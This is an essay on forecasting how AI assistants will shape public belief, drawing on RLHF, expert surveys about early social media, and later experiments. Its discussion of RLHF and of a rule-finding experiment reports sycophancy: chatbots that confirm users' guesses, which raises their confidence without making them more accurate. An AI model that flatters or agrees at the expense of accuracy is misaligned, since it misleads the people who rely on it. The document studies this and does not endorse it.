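# Forecasting how AI assistants will affect what people believe: lessons from the first users of social media

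## Forecasting from the first users of a technology

At first, people who want to know how a new medium will affect public opinion can study only its early adopters, who use it while most of the population does not. Social media went through this period in the 2000s, and surveys from 2004 to 2010 record what experts expected of it. People now make similar forecasts about AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which are conversational systems built on large language models. Some forecasters expect assistants to improve what people believe, some expect them to do harm, and some expect little change.

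All of them draw conclusions about users and products they cannot observe from those they can. That inference can go wrong in four ways. Later users may respond differently from the first ones. The company may change the product's design or aims. Some effects may appear only when a large share of the population uses the product, and these may reach people who never use it. The forecaster may also have measured the wrong outcome from the start.

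### What a feed does and what an assistant does

A social media feed is the stream of posts a person sees on opening a site such as Facebook or X. Software selects and orders these posts, which other people have already written. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. An engagement-based feed instead relies on predictions of what users are "most likely to engage with", as Narayanan puts it in *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*. Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, replies, time spent or return visits. On Twitter in early 2023, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the engagement-based feed included posts from accounts the user did not follow, while the chronological feed showed posts from such accounts only when a followed account reposted them.

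An AI assistant composes a new reply to each request rather than choosing from a stock of posts, and developers train it to do so in two broad stages. They first train a model to predict how a text continues, using an enormous collection of writing. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes one openly published collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 85% of them from an archive of the public web. A model with only this training tends to reproduce whatever patterns its text contained, including harmful ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" to mean everything after this stage. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, people rank alternative replies. Second, developers combine the rankings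 where several people judged the same reply. Third, they use the result to build a second model, the reward model, which can score any reply. Fourth, they adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The raters' tastes therefore shape the assistant. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues note in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that people tend to reward replies that echo their own sentiments. This is one source of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers also choose who the raters are, what instructions they get and what happens when they disagree. If a company changes those choices, its assistant may answer the same question differently.

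### Effects on belief, and how they come apart

Epistemic effects are effects on what people believe and how they come to believe it. Summerfield and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for effects on citizens' ability to make informed choices about representatives and issues. Under the broader definition, researchers could measure at least four things: whether beliefs are accurate, whether people agree on the facts, whether their confidence fits the evidence, and whether they judge independently. An assistant can improve one of these while making another worse.

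The best evidence on such effects comes from randomized experiments, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance, give the groups different treatments and compare the averages. The groups should differ at the outset only by luck, so a large gap afterwards is probably due to the treatment. When the outcome is a share of people, researchers state the gap in percentage points. A rise from 20% to 26% is 6 percentage points, although it is also a 30% increase. When studies use different scales, researchers often divide the gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a gain of 3 points is 0.2 standard deviations.

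In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) ran an experiment of this type in which people using an ordinary chatbot grew more confident, though few found the right answer. They asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 with a chatbot's help. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each round, participants stated a guess, said how sure they were, and received another example from the chatbot. Only 5.9% of those using the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the same chatbot was made to give random even-number sequences regardless of the participant's guess. The difference is 23.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 13 to 34. The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

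Their explanation applies even to users who are neither biased nor lazy. Suppose someone guesses "numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. The example fits the guess, so a reasonable person who takes it for a fair sample grows more certain. But the chatbot chose the example because of the guess, so it gives no evidence about the rule. The task is a five-minute puzzle, built so that a guess can be too narrow and still be confirmed repeatedly. The 23.6 points are therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect on political beliefs. The result does establish that a survey asking users whether they feel better informed could show a gain when they are worse informed.

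Agreement can mislead in a similar way. A crowd's average guess is often better than most individual guesses, partly because independent errors cancel out. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, an experiment with 144 people, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that even mild social influence could undo this advantage. They report that estimates grew more alike and people grew more confident, but neither the group nor its members became more accurate. Social influence does not always hurt accuracy. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* cites several experiments in which estimates improved when people saw those of others. An observer can therefore infer little from convergence alone about whether people have converged on the truth.

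*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of this problem in which a news story carries a label giving an AI's verdict on whether the story is true. Readers arrive one after another. Each has a private impression of the story and sees both the label and the earlier readers' verdicts. If the label is at least as reliable as one reader's impression, the first reader does best to follow it, whatever her own impression. Her verdict then reveals nothing about that impression, so the second reader is in the same position, as is every reader after that, and even a thousand matching verdicts provide no evidence beyond the label.

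Whether this is bad depends on how accurate the label is. Suppose readers' own impressions are right 70% of the time and the label is right 80% of the time. If all readers defer to the label, the crowd is also right 80% of the time. If they give the label less weight than their own impressions, the formulas of Lu and colleagues imply that early readers lead the crowd to the right answer in about 62% of cases when the label is wrong, and to the wrong answer in about 11% of cases when it is right. The crowd is then right 83% of the time, three points more than with deference. Deference gives better results once the label's accuracy exceeds about 84.5%. Real readers fell between these two cases. In data from an earlier experiment, with 480 sequences of 11 people each, the average participant gave the AI about half the weight of her own impression, though a minority followed it outright. When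 the AI was wrong, the groups that saw its answer ended up right well under half the time.

Independence is the hardest of the four to measure, because people may not notice losing it. One risk that *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) classifies is that a person adopts an AI's reasoning and believes she reasoned independently, in which case asking her would not help much.

### From an early effect to a later one

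Some notation makes the inference easier to inspect. Fix one measure, say the share of factual questions that people answer correctly. Let E(G, v, a) be the average effect on that measure for user group G, with product version v, when a share a of the population uses the product. The effect is relative to how the same people would have done had the product not existed. Write G₁, v₁ and a₁ for the early users, the early version and the small early share, and G₂, v₂ and a₂ for the later ones. The later effect minus the early effect is then the sum of three terms:

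E(G₂, v₂, a₂) − E(G₁, v₁, a₁) =

- [E(G₂, v₁, a₁) − E(G₁, v₁, a₁)], the users term
- plus [E(G₂, v₂, a₁) − E(G₂, v₁, a₁)], the product term
- plus [E(G₂, v₂, a₂) − E(G₂, v₂, a₁)], the scale term.

The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation is true by arithmetic. It is useful because a forecaster who says the early effect will last must explain why each term is near zero or why the terms happen to offset one another.

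Here are two examples. **All the numbers are invented**, and they stand for percentage points on the factual questions.

| Situation | A hopeful start | A worrying start |
|---|---|---|
| Early users, early version, small share | +6 | −4 |
| Later users, early version, small share | +2 | −1 |
| Later users, later version, small share | −1 | +2 |
| Later users, later version, large share | −3 | +1 |

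In the hopeful case, the first users are curious people who check what the assistant tells them, and they gain 6 points. Later users check less and gain only 2, so the users term is −4. The company then retunes the assistant to keep people talking, which lowers the effect to −1, a product term of −3. Once most of the population uses the assistant, newspapers lose readers and cut their reporting, which leaves the assistant with less to draw on. The effect settles at −3, so the scale term is −2. A forecast based on the first users' gain, even if that gain was measured perfectly, would be 9 points too high and have the wrong sign.

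A pessimist can do the same thing. Suppose the first users are mostly enthusiasts with pet theories, which the assistant encourages, and they lose 4 points. Later users ask about ordinary matters and lose only 1. The company then reduces the flattery, which brings the effect to +2. Mass use lowers it to +1, because many people now share the same mistakes. The terms are +3, +3 and −1. Terms can have different signs, and a forecaster can be right about the total because two mistakes cancelled.

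The size of each term depends on which change comes first. If the product changes first in the hopeful case, the careful early users might lose only 1 point from the retuning, which leaves the effect at +5. Swapping in the later users then takes it from +5 to −1. The product term is now −1 and the users term −6, instead of −3 and −4, though the sum is still −7. So when the redesign hurts one group more than the other, as it does here, there is no single correct answer to how much of a failed forecast was due to the users and how much to the product.

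The effect of a product version can also depend on which version came before it, and the single letter v does not capture this. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users of X to a chronological feed or one curated by the platform for seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological to the curated feed increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. Part of the reason seems to be that people on the curated feed had begun to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the switch.

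Experiments can estimate only some of these quantities. To estimate the users term, a researcher can recruit people who do not yet use an assistant and give one to a random half of them. Estimating the product term requires access to both versions of the assistant, and the later one may not exist yet. The scale term is difficult because a widely used assistant can also affect people who do not use it. Suppose it lowers everyone's score by 3 points, including non-users', by weakening the press they all rely on. An experiment comparing users with non-users would then show no effect.

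Methodologists treat these as problems of external validity. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) quotes the standard definition, which is whether a causal relationship holds over "variation in persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes". Persons correspond to the users term, treatments to the product term, and outcomes to the choice of measure. Scale is one aspect of the setting.

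*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott 2015) shows how large the users term can be in practice, using unusually good data from a programme far from politics. The company Opower ran 111 randomized trials, covering 8.6 million households, of mailed letters that compared a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. The first ten trials found average savings of about 1.7%, and the next 101 averaged 1.26%. An earlier academic pilot, with some 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times larger than the first ten trials did. The letters changed little, so savings fell mostly because of who received them. Utilities in environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with heavy users of electricity, who had more to cut.

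Correcting for known household characteristics did not fix the forecast. Predictions from the first ten sites were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high, and one correction method increased the error. Electric heating was associated with larger savings in the early data and was more common in the later homes, so the method raised the forecast when it should have lowered it. Still, savings were positive at all 111 sites. The early trials were right about the direction of the effect and off by about a quarter on its size, a much smaller error than in the invented example above. Early results can also understate a product's effect. Allcott points out that organisations keen to try a new programme may already run other good ones and so gain less from it. Similarly, well-read early users of an assistant might gain less from it than later users.

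The equation does not prevent the fourth error, because all three terms concern a measure that someone has already chosen. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching feeds in either direction did not change affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing political side rather than disagreement over policy. If they had measured only that, they would have reported that the curated feed had no effect and missed the shift in opinions. That shift is not a gain or loss in accuracy, so finding out whether the feed left people better informed would have required asking them factual questions.

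## What early users and experts expected of social media

The fullest record of what informed people expected comes from surveys that the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group, began running with Elon University in 2004. The organisers wrote short statements about life about ten years ahead and asked experts whether they agreed and why. Nearly all the statements were about "the internet". Facebook opened in February 2004, at first only to students at one university, so most respondents to the first survey had little or no social media to judge.

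### Three surveys

*The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports a survey of 1,286 people in the autumn of 2004. One statement they were asked about was that by 2014 most people would use the internet "in a way that filters out information" challenging their political and social views, and that this would "further polarize political discourse" and make it hard or impossible to reach consensus on public problems. Of the respondents, 32% agreed, 37% disagreed, 13% challenged the statement (an option for people who objected to its premise or wording), and 18% skipped it.

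In Elon University's *The 2008 Survey*, 578 experts responded to a statement about the year 2020: "Social tolerance has advanced significantly due in great part to the Internet." In this scenario, wider exposure to other people's views would increase tolerance, and the signs would include less violence and fewer hate crimes. Of the experts, 56% mostly disagreed and 32% mostly agreed.

In the winter of 2009–10, respondents had to choose between two opposite statements. The first was that by 2020 "people's use of the Internet has enhanced human intelligence", so that people were smarter and made better choices, and that Nicholas Carr was wrong. Carr, an American technology writer, had argued in a 2008 essay, "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", that searching and skimming online were weakening his ability to concentrate. The second was that Carr was right, and that the internet had not enhanced intelligence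 and might even be lowering the IQs of heavy users.

Sources give two figures for this result, and both are correct because they describe different groups. The summary of *The Future of the Internet* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reports that 76% of all 895 respondents chose the hopeful statement. The university's 2020 retrospective reports 81% for the 371 longtime experts who had regularly taken part in the surveys. Together, these figures imply that about 72% of the other 524 respondents chose it, so the longtime experts were somewhat more hopeful than the rest.

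| Year and statement | Respondents | Agreed | Disagreed | Challenged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004: people filter out opposing views, politics polarizes | 1,286 | 32% | 37% | 13% | 18% |
| 2004: groups of zealots solidify and grow | 1,286 | 48% | 22% | 11% | 19% |
| 2004: larger social networks raise trust | 1,286 | 39% | 20% | 27% | 15% |
| 2004: civic involvement rises substantially | 1,286 | 42% | 29% | 13% | 17% |
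| 2008: the internet advances tolerance | 578 experts | 32% | 56% | not offered | 13% |
| 2008: the same | all 1,196 | 33% | 55% | not offered | 11% |
| 2010: the internet enhances intelligence | 371 experts | 81% | 16% | not offered | 4% |
| 2010: the same | all 895 | 76% | 21% | not offered | 2% |

The 32% and 81% figures come from different questions with different permitted answers, so the increase does not show a shift from pessimism to optimism. The figures do suggest that the same sort of people, within about two years, could be pessimistic about tolerance and very optimistic about intelligence.

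None of the samples was random. For the first survey, the organisers emailed just under 1,000 people, many of whom had published predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995, and asked them to pass the invitation on. About half of those who replied had been online before 1993. Fox and colleagues describe most of them as elite "knowledge workers" with fast connections at home and at work, at a time when 34% of American adults had one at home or at work. *The Future of the Internet III* (Anderson and Rainie, 2008) again surveyed people who had made predictions in the early 1990s, and added members of technical organisations. These respondents knew the technology unusually well, but they were quite unlike most of the people whose behaviour they had to predict.

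The wording of the statements also makes the results harder to interpret. Fox and colleagues admit that they packed several ideas into some statements, and that many experts accepted one part and rejected another. The statement about trust is the clearest example. Many respondents thought networks would grow but saw no reason why trust should follow, and 27% challenged the statement. One anonymous respondent agreed that people would filter but doubted that this would polarize them. He or she suspected that meeting opposing views polarizes people, and that ignorance might make them more tolerant. The 32% therefore probably understates how many experts expected filtering.

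### How the respondents reasoned

Elon University's *The 2004 Survey* reproduces a selection of the written answers on filtering, so it can show which arguments people made but not how common each one was.

Some respondents generalized from their own lives online. Peter Van Ness of the Van Ness Group wrote that in his "personal experience" people were having far more constructive and spirited dialogue than before, and that "we are better informed and can check our facts quickly and easily". This may well have been true of him and the people he talked to. In the 2010 survey Craig Newmark, who founded the classified-advertising site Craigslist, described using Google to test a hunch and sometimes finding out that he was wrong before he spoke. Checking like this does improve accuracy, but other users may not have the habit. A few respondents recognized that their own experience might not be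 a reliable guide. Richard Hall, a professor of information science, drew on his own experience when he agreed in 2008 that the internet would spread tolerance, but he added that this might be "partly a wishful feeling".

Pessimists also generalised from early experiences, in their case bad ones. Catherine Fitzpatrick, a human rights advocate, had watched bulletin boards, games and virtual worlds grow, and concluded that people become more hateful as they gain anonymity and tools of expression. Her evidence came from early users and from places where anonymity was common. Susan Crawford, a law professor, wrote in 2008 that five years earlier she would have expected technology to encourage tolerance, but that she now thought people needed to meet in person and work towards a common goal.

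Other optimistic arguments were stronger than anecdotes. Benjamin Compaine, who wrote about media ownership, noted that people a century earlier typically bought newspapers that reinforced their own point of view. He saw nothing new in filtering and predicted that compromise would survive it. Alexandra Samuel, then at Harvard, argued that people also gather online as baseball fans, dog owners and amateur carpenters, and that politics always comes up in such groups. A person who avoids opposing views in political forums could still meet them there. The optimists also had data from an October 2004 Pew report, cited by Fox and colleagues, which found that internet users were not shutting themselves in echo chambers. Even if accurate, that finding may apply only to the internet and its users in 2004.

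Respondents disagreed about who would do the filtering, and the disagreement turned out to matter a good deal. One anonymous respondent thought narrow filtering "highly unlikely", in part because most users would lack the skill or interest to set their preferences so tightly. This assumed that users would continue to set their own filters. Another respondent agreed that most people would not understand the filters, but anticipated a change in the product and expected information to be filtered anyway, in ways that were "surreptitious and insidious".

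The other sources of error also came up, usually in a sentence or two from one person. In an answer about file-sharing, the sociologist Eszter Hargittai pointed to the difference in users, warning that "the average user knows less than academics/journalists tend to assume". Respondents disagreed about the effect of scale. Keith Fulton, an executive at Verizon, expected the quality of political debate to rise in proportion to the number of people online. Alejandro Pisanty, a Mexican computing director, wrote four years later, "Hate scales, goodwill does not seem to." Neither gave data, and so few people were using social media yet that there was probably little to give.

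### The books and essays

The strongest optimistic books were more careful than their reputation suggests. In *The Wealth of Networks*, Benkler (2006) argued that the internet should be compared with the commercial mass media of the twentieth century, not with the 1990s dream of a world in which everyone was a pamphleteer. He saw two changes from mass media. Connections now ran between all points of the network instead of outward from a few broadcasters, and the cost of addressing a national audience had fallen by a factor of roughly a thousand. He thought people who could speak publicly would start to observe events as possible material for public debate. They could also check claims themselves, because online writers linked to their sources.

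One of Benkler's examples was Sinclair Broadcasting, which owned 62 television stations and planned to show a film attacking the Democratic candidate John Kerry shortly before the 2004 election. Bloggers organized a boycott of its advertisers, and Sinclair dropped its plan to broadcast the film in full. Benkler thought this showed that scattered individuals could check a media owner's power. He also answered what he called the Babel objection, that public debate fragments and polarizes when everyone speaks. He argued, roughly, that readers and writers would do the filtering. Communities of interest would pick out good material and link to it, and the best of it would rise to widely read sites. His argument depends on people choosing what to link to and what to read.

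Clay Shirky's *Here Comes Everybody* (2008) is mainly about organising. Slee's (2008) review, also titled *Here Comes Everybody*, quotes Shirky describing "a remarkable increase in our ability to share", cooperate and act together outside traditional institutions. Borrup's review, *Clay Shirky*, notes that he denied this would lead to a "post-hierarchical paradise". Shirky's central claim could be true even if people who organised more easily believed more falsehoods. Answering a question about reading and writing in the 2010 survey, he said the choice "says more about the demographic of the answerer" than about the future.

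In *Liberation Technology* (2010), the political scientist Larry Diamond argued that information technology could help democracy. He used the title phrase for any such technology that can expand political, social or economic freedom, and explicitly included Facebook and Twitter. One of his examples was from China, where in 2003 police detained a young migrant, Sun Zhigang, who was beaten to death in custody. A newspaper reported it, websites spread the story, and within months the government announced that it would close more than 800 detention centres for migrants. Another example was Malaysia, where the government dominated print and broadcasting. The online newspaper Malaysiakini became the country's most visited news site, and in 2008 the ruling coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament.

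Diamond himself gave several reasons not to read too much into these examples. After the Sun affair, officials jailed the editor who had exposed it. China employed some 50,000 internet police and paid a quarter of a million people to post pro-government comments. Diamond found it hard to separate Malaysiakini's influence from the effects of social change and the government's own blunders. He also recalled that Victorians had expected the telegraph to bring peace. He thought the contest between democrats and autocrats would depend on political organisation and deeper social forces as well as technology. Later that year, in *Liberation vs. Control*, Deibert and Rohozinski (2010) called the choice between those two labels misleading.

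Some writers had dissented in print from the start. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that democracy needs people to encounter material they would not have chosen and to share some experiences. He warned that people online could hear "echoes of their own voices" and wall themselves off from everyone else. He drew on research into group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking among themselves. Respondents to the 2004 and 2008 surveys cited him by name, some to agree and others to say flatly that he was wrong. Henry Jenkins of MIT thought Sunstein was partly right but underrated how much people's hobbies and friendships cut across political lines.

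Malcolm Gladwell argued in "Small Change", a *New Yorker* essay of October 2010, that social media were poorly suited to organizing risky protest. His example was the sit-ins of 1960, which began when four Black students in Greensboro, North Carolina, refused to leave a whites-only lunch counter. He argued that people take such risks because close friends are taking them too, and that movements need discipline and leaders, while social media connect acquaintances in loose networks. Gladwell granted that acquaintances are a good source of new information, so a reader could accept his argument about protest and still expect social media to leave people better informed.

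In *The Net Delusion*, published in January 2011, Evgeny Morozov argued that Western commentators had greatly overstated Twitter's role in the 2009 Iranian protests. He also argued that authoritarian governments could use the internet to watch dissidents, spread propaganda and keep everyone else entertained.

### What the Arab Spring seemed to prove

Morozov's timing was unlucky, because Tunisia's president fled the country on 14 January 2011 and Egypt's resigned on 11 February, after protests that activists had publicised and partly organised on Facebook. CIPE, an American organisation that promotes private enterprise and democracy, wrote that questions about liberation technology had been "largely academic" until these revolutions, which it described as "spurred on by Facebook". CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* treats the Arab Spring as the high point of the belief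 that social media would help movements for freedom.

In February 2011 it was natural to infer that Gladwell had been wrong. He had said that networks of acquaintances could not sustain dangerous protest, but huge crowds in Egypt were facing the police. Optimists could also point to the Egyptian government's decision to cut off the internet on 28 January, which suggested that it feared what people were doing online. But the crowds stayed out during the shutdown, which gave sceptics a reason to think that the protests could do without Facebook once they had begun.

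The evidence was weaker than it looked, because nobody could observe Egypt without Facebook, and protesters in Iran had used similar tools in 2009 and lost. More importantly here, even if Facebook did help to bring down a government, it did so by helping people act together. This is weak evidence about whether users' beliefs became more accurate or whether they came to agree on the facts. An activist needs to know that others are angry and where they will meet, and a tool can be excellent at conveying that even if it is poor at separating true reports from false ones. CSIS adds that the sites later became tools of harassment, censorship and misinformation.

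### Carr, Cascio and the neglect of emotion

The dispute that respondents were asked about in the 2010 survey is the clearest case of forecasters focusing on the wrong outcome. Jamais Cascio, a futurist at the Institute for the Future, had answered Carr in 2009 with an essay called "Get Smarter". He accepted that the new media could make it harder to concentrate, but he thought people were developing "fluid intelligence", which he described as the ability to find meaning in confusion and solve new problems without relying on what they already know. He also hoped that better software would help people find and assess information. Google's research director, Peter Norvig, argued that when there are thousands of articles on a topic, it makes sense to skim first and then concentrate on the best.

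When Carr was asked to judge a statement that he was wrong, he wrote that he felt "compelled to agree with myself". He added that average IQ scores would not capture the shift he had in mind, from contemplative thinking to something quicker and more utilitarian. Both sides were therefore discussing thinking, though they disagreed about how to measure it.

Ten years later, Elon University interviewed nine of the experts again. In its *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020), Cascio says that he "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He and his colleagues had seen the internet as a technology of the mind, but had equated "mind" with "intelligence". This was an easy mistake in the 2000s, because blogs and similar tools mostly made information easier to find. Cascio now thinks that the internet was always more a medium for interaction, and that platforms such as Facebook,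 which press users to respond, did far more damage than Google. He says that if Carr had asked whether Facebook was making people stupid, it would be difficult to answer no.

He also remembers people worrying that Google, by organising the world's information, would make everyone think alike. He had not expected that to happen, and by 2020 he saw "alternative facts and conflicting realities". Correctly predicting better access to information would not have helped anyone predict anger, or whether people would accept facts they disliked.

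Cascio's explanation of how a forecast went wrong is persuasive, partly because he was criticising himself, but it does not prove that social media caused what he describes. He gave the interview in October 2020, during a pandemic and just before a bitter American election, and his claim about anger was a judgment rather than a measurement. Carr, in the same set of interviews, said research had supported his original view, so he did not think he had been watching the wrong thing.

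Larry Press, a professor at California State University, made a better forecast in the 2010 survey. He wrote that changes in emotion and personality would probably be more marked than changes in intelligence. The survey had no response option for this view, so his answer was counted only as agreeing or disagreeing with Carr.

Cascio adds that "a lot of us a decade ago were simply too optimistic". This is a fair description of himself, and perhaps of the 81%, but it is wrong about expert opinion as a whole. In 2008 most of the experts rejected the idea that the internet would make people more tolerant. In 2004 respondents split fairly evenly over filtering, and more than twice as many expected extremist groups to grow as did not. The belief that everyone was optimistic is a mistake of hindsight, and a forecaster who leaned towards pessimism because of it would be correcting for a bias that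 the experts as a group did not have.

Some pessimists were surprised too. Christine Boese, who had studied online arguments for her doctorate in the 1990s, predicted in 2008 that the internet would strengthen the extremes and shrink the middle. In 2020 she told Elon University that events had "greatly surprised" her. She had thought this kind of polarization depended on the distance between people online, and had not expected it to spread to everyday life face to face. She blamed cable television, where she had worked, as well as social media. She said that algorithmic feeds were not yet a powerful social force when she made her forecast.

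## What social media turned out to do to public reasoning

Researchers now know a fair amount about what happens to people who stop using a platform for a few weeks, but much less about what happened to whole countries once nearly everyone had joined. Most of the early forecasts were about whole countries, so researchers can judge only some of them right or wrong.

### The pattern across 496 studies

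The broadest survey of the field is *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022). They searched for studies published before mid-September 2021 and kept 496. "Digital media" here covers anything from having internet access to seeing particular posts on Facebook. For the ten most studied political outcomes, they recorded 354 findings and classed the direction of each as good or bad for democracy.

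The most favourable findings were about political participation. People who used digital media more tended to take part in politics more, whether by sharing a message or by protesting under a repressive government. Most findings on political knowledge and on the variety of news people saw were also favourable, though less consistently. Heavier use was also associated with lower trust in institutions and with more hate, polarization, populism and exposure to misinformation. Only 24 of the articles had designs that could distinguish causation from correlation, and their results broadly followed the same pattern.

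The good news came mostly from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the bad news mostly from Europe and the United States. Some of this contrast depends on what counts as bad. In Malaysia, one of Diamond's hopeful cases, internet exposure reduced support for the authoritarian government. *The Political Economy of Social Media*, by Campante, Durante and Tesei, describes a study in which the spread of mobile internet lowered trust in government. The drop apparently came from countries without a free press, where people could now read about official misconduct. Those people may have trusted their governments less because they were better informed.

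A serious limitation of the review is that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues could count the directions of effects but not combine their sizes, so a hundred tiny effects would look the same as a hundred large ones. They also found few null results, possibly because researchers do not publish them. Results also seem to depend on whether researchers shared their data. For outcomes such as participation and trust, 76% of the findings that pointed in either direction were favourable when researchers had not shared their data, compared with 58% when they had, though the second figure rests on only 33 findings.

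One of the reviewers, Stephan Lewandowsky, made a stronger claim in the University of Bristol's *New international study concludes digital media can fuel polarisation and populism*. He said that in mature democracies social media use "causes increased polarisation and decreased trust in institutions". The largest experiment on the question, published two years after the review, gives little support to the claim about polarization.

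### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some of their 2,897 participants to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated knew less about the news afterwards, and their positions on issues were less polarized by about 0.10 standard deviations. Their affective polarization also fell by 0.06 standard deviations, but this could have been due to chance.

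Allcott and Gentzkow then ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election, with a team that included employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom had been spending more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. The study therefore compares five more weeks away with five weeks of ordinary use.

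Leaving Facebook lowered news knowledge by about 0.10 standard deviations, a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and other participants. Participants had to tell real recent events from invented ones, and those who had left were less likely to know, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They did slightly better, by 0.04 standard deviations, on a separate test that mixed true statements with misinformation then in circulation, but this difference missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. They were less inclined to believe that the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots.

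People on Facebook seem to have picked up more real news and also, less certainly, a few more falsehoods. The overall knowledge score, which combined these two tests with one on the candidates' policies, barely changed. Someone who looked only at that score would conclude that Facebook made no difference to what people knew.

The loss of news knowledge makes sense because people who left Facebook spent little of the freed time on other news. Participants who stayed spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. Those who left spent roughly one extra minute a day in news apps and ten extra minutes in other social media apps, including Instagram. They also reported getting less political information from television and online news.

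Neither deactivation had a clear effect on polarization. Affective polarization fell by an estimated 0.03 standard deviations on each platform. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that it has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year in the United States since 1978, so five weeks away would undo about a year and a half of growth. But the estimated fall is very uncertain, and the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. The estimate for issue polarization is more precise. It rules out a change as big as 0.04 standard deviations, which conflicts with the 0.10 found in 2018. Perhaps a presidential campaign reaches people everywhere, so leaving one platform changes little. The two studies also asked about different issues.

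Later experiments help to explain the effect on knowledge. Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, asked 3,395 people in France and Germany to follow two accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. Those who followed news organisations learned more about current affairs than those who followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art, so a platform's effect on its users' knowledge depends partly on whom they follow. Advertising seems to matter less. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on knowledge or polarization, even with 36,906 people in the Facebook sample alone.

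### What a few weeks away cannot show

Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook deactivation study, and 52,821 agreed to take part and to leave Facebook if paid. The results do not cover anyone who would have refused to give up Facebook for $150. Five weeks away may also be too short to undo habits and opinions formed over ten years. A person who leaves on their own still lives among people who stayed and votes for politicians who campaign online.

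*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials work well for outcomes that belong to separate individuals but poorly for the polarization of a society. Economists have tried to estimate society-wide effects with natural experiments, in which a technology reaches some places earlier than others for reasons that have little to do with politics. VKontakte, a Russian social network, grew out of one university in St Petersburg. It later had more users in cities that happened to have sent many students to that university when the network's founder studied there. Campante and colleagues report that these cities also had more and larger protests after the disputed elections of 2011, more hate crimes against ethnic minorities, and more people with extreme xenophobic views.

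Natural experiments have found different political effects in different places. In Europe, faster mobile internet increased votes for parties that favour native-born people over immigrants. In the United States, Donald Trump won a smaller share of the vote in 2016 and 2020 in places where Twitter caught on early because of a 2007 festival.

Effects have also reversed as politicians adapted. Broadband at first lowered turnout in Italy, because supporters of the more extreme parties became less likely to vote. Then the Five Star Movement, a new party that organised through the site Meetup, grew fastest in the places with the best broadband and brought many of those voters back. Social media can also affect people who never use it. In France, more tweets about an event led newspapers and broadcasters to cover it more.

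These studies can detect changes that a deactivation experiment misses. But they mostly measure votes, protests and crimes, and several track internet access rather than social media. They provide little evidence about whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

### Filter bubbles, fake news and rabbit holes

Research has given little support to three popular accounts of how social media misleads people, at least in their strong forms. The newsletter Platformer covered a review of the evidence under the headline *Three social media narratives we can probably retire*.

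A filter bubble is a feed so personalised that the user rarely meets an opposing view. Several of the studies that Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed found that social media and search engines widened the range of news sources people saw. People's online contacts do cluster by ideology, but like-minded friends may still share articles from many outlets. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what some Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in those users' attitudes. Their paper, "Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing", is listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

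The sociologist Petter Törnberg goes further, according to Reason's *Social Media Interaction Does Not Improve Political Knowledge*. He argues that digital media polarize people by bringing them into more contact with the other side, which encourages them to sort into partisan camps. The experimental evidence on this is mixed. Seeing opposing views on Twitter made people more polarized in one experiment, but seeing news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced affective polarization in another. The reviewers point out that even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often people met opposing views before social media.

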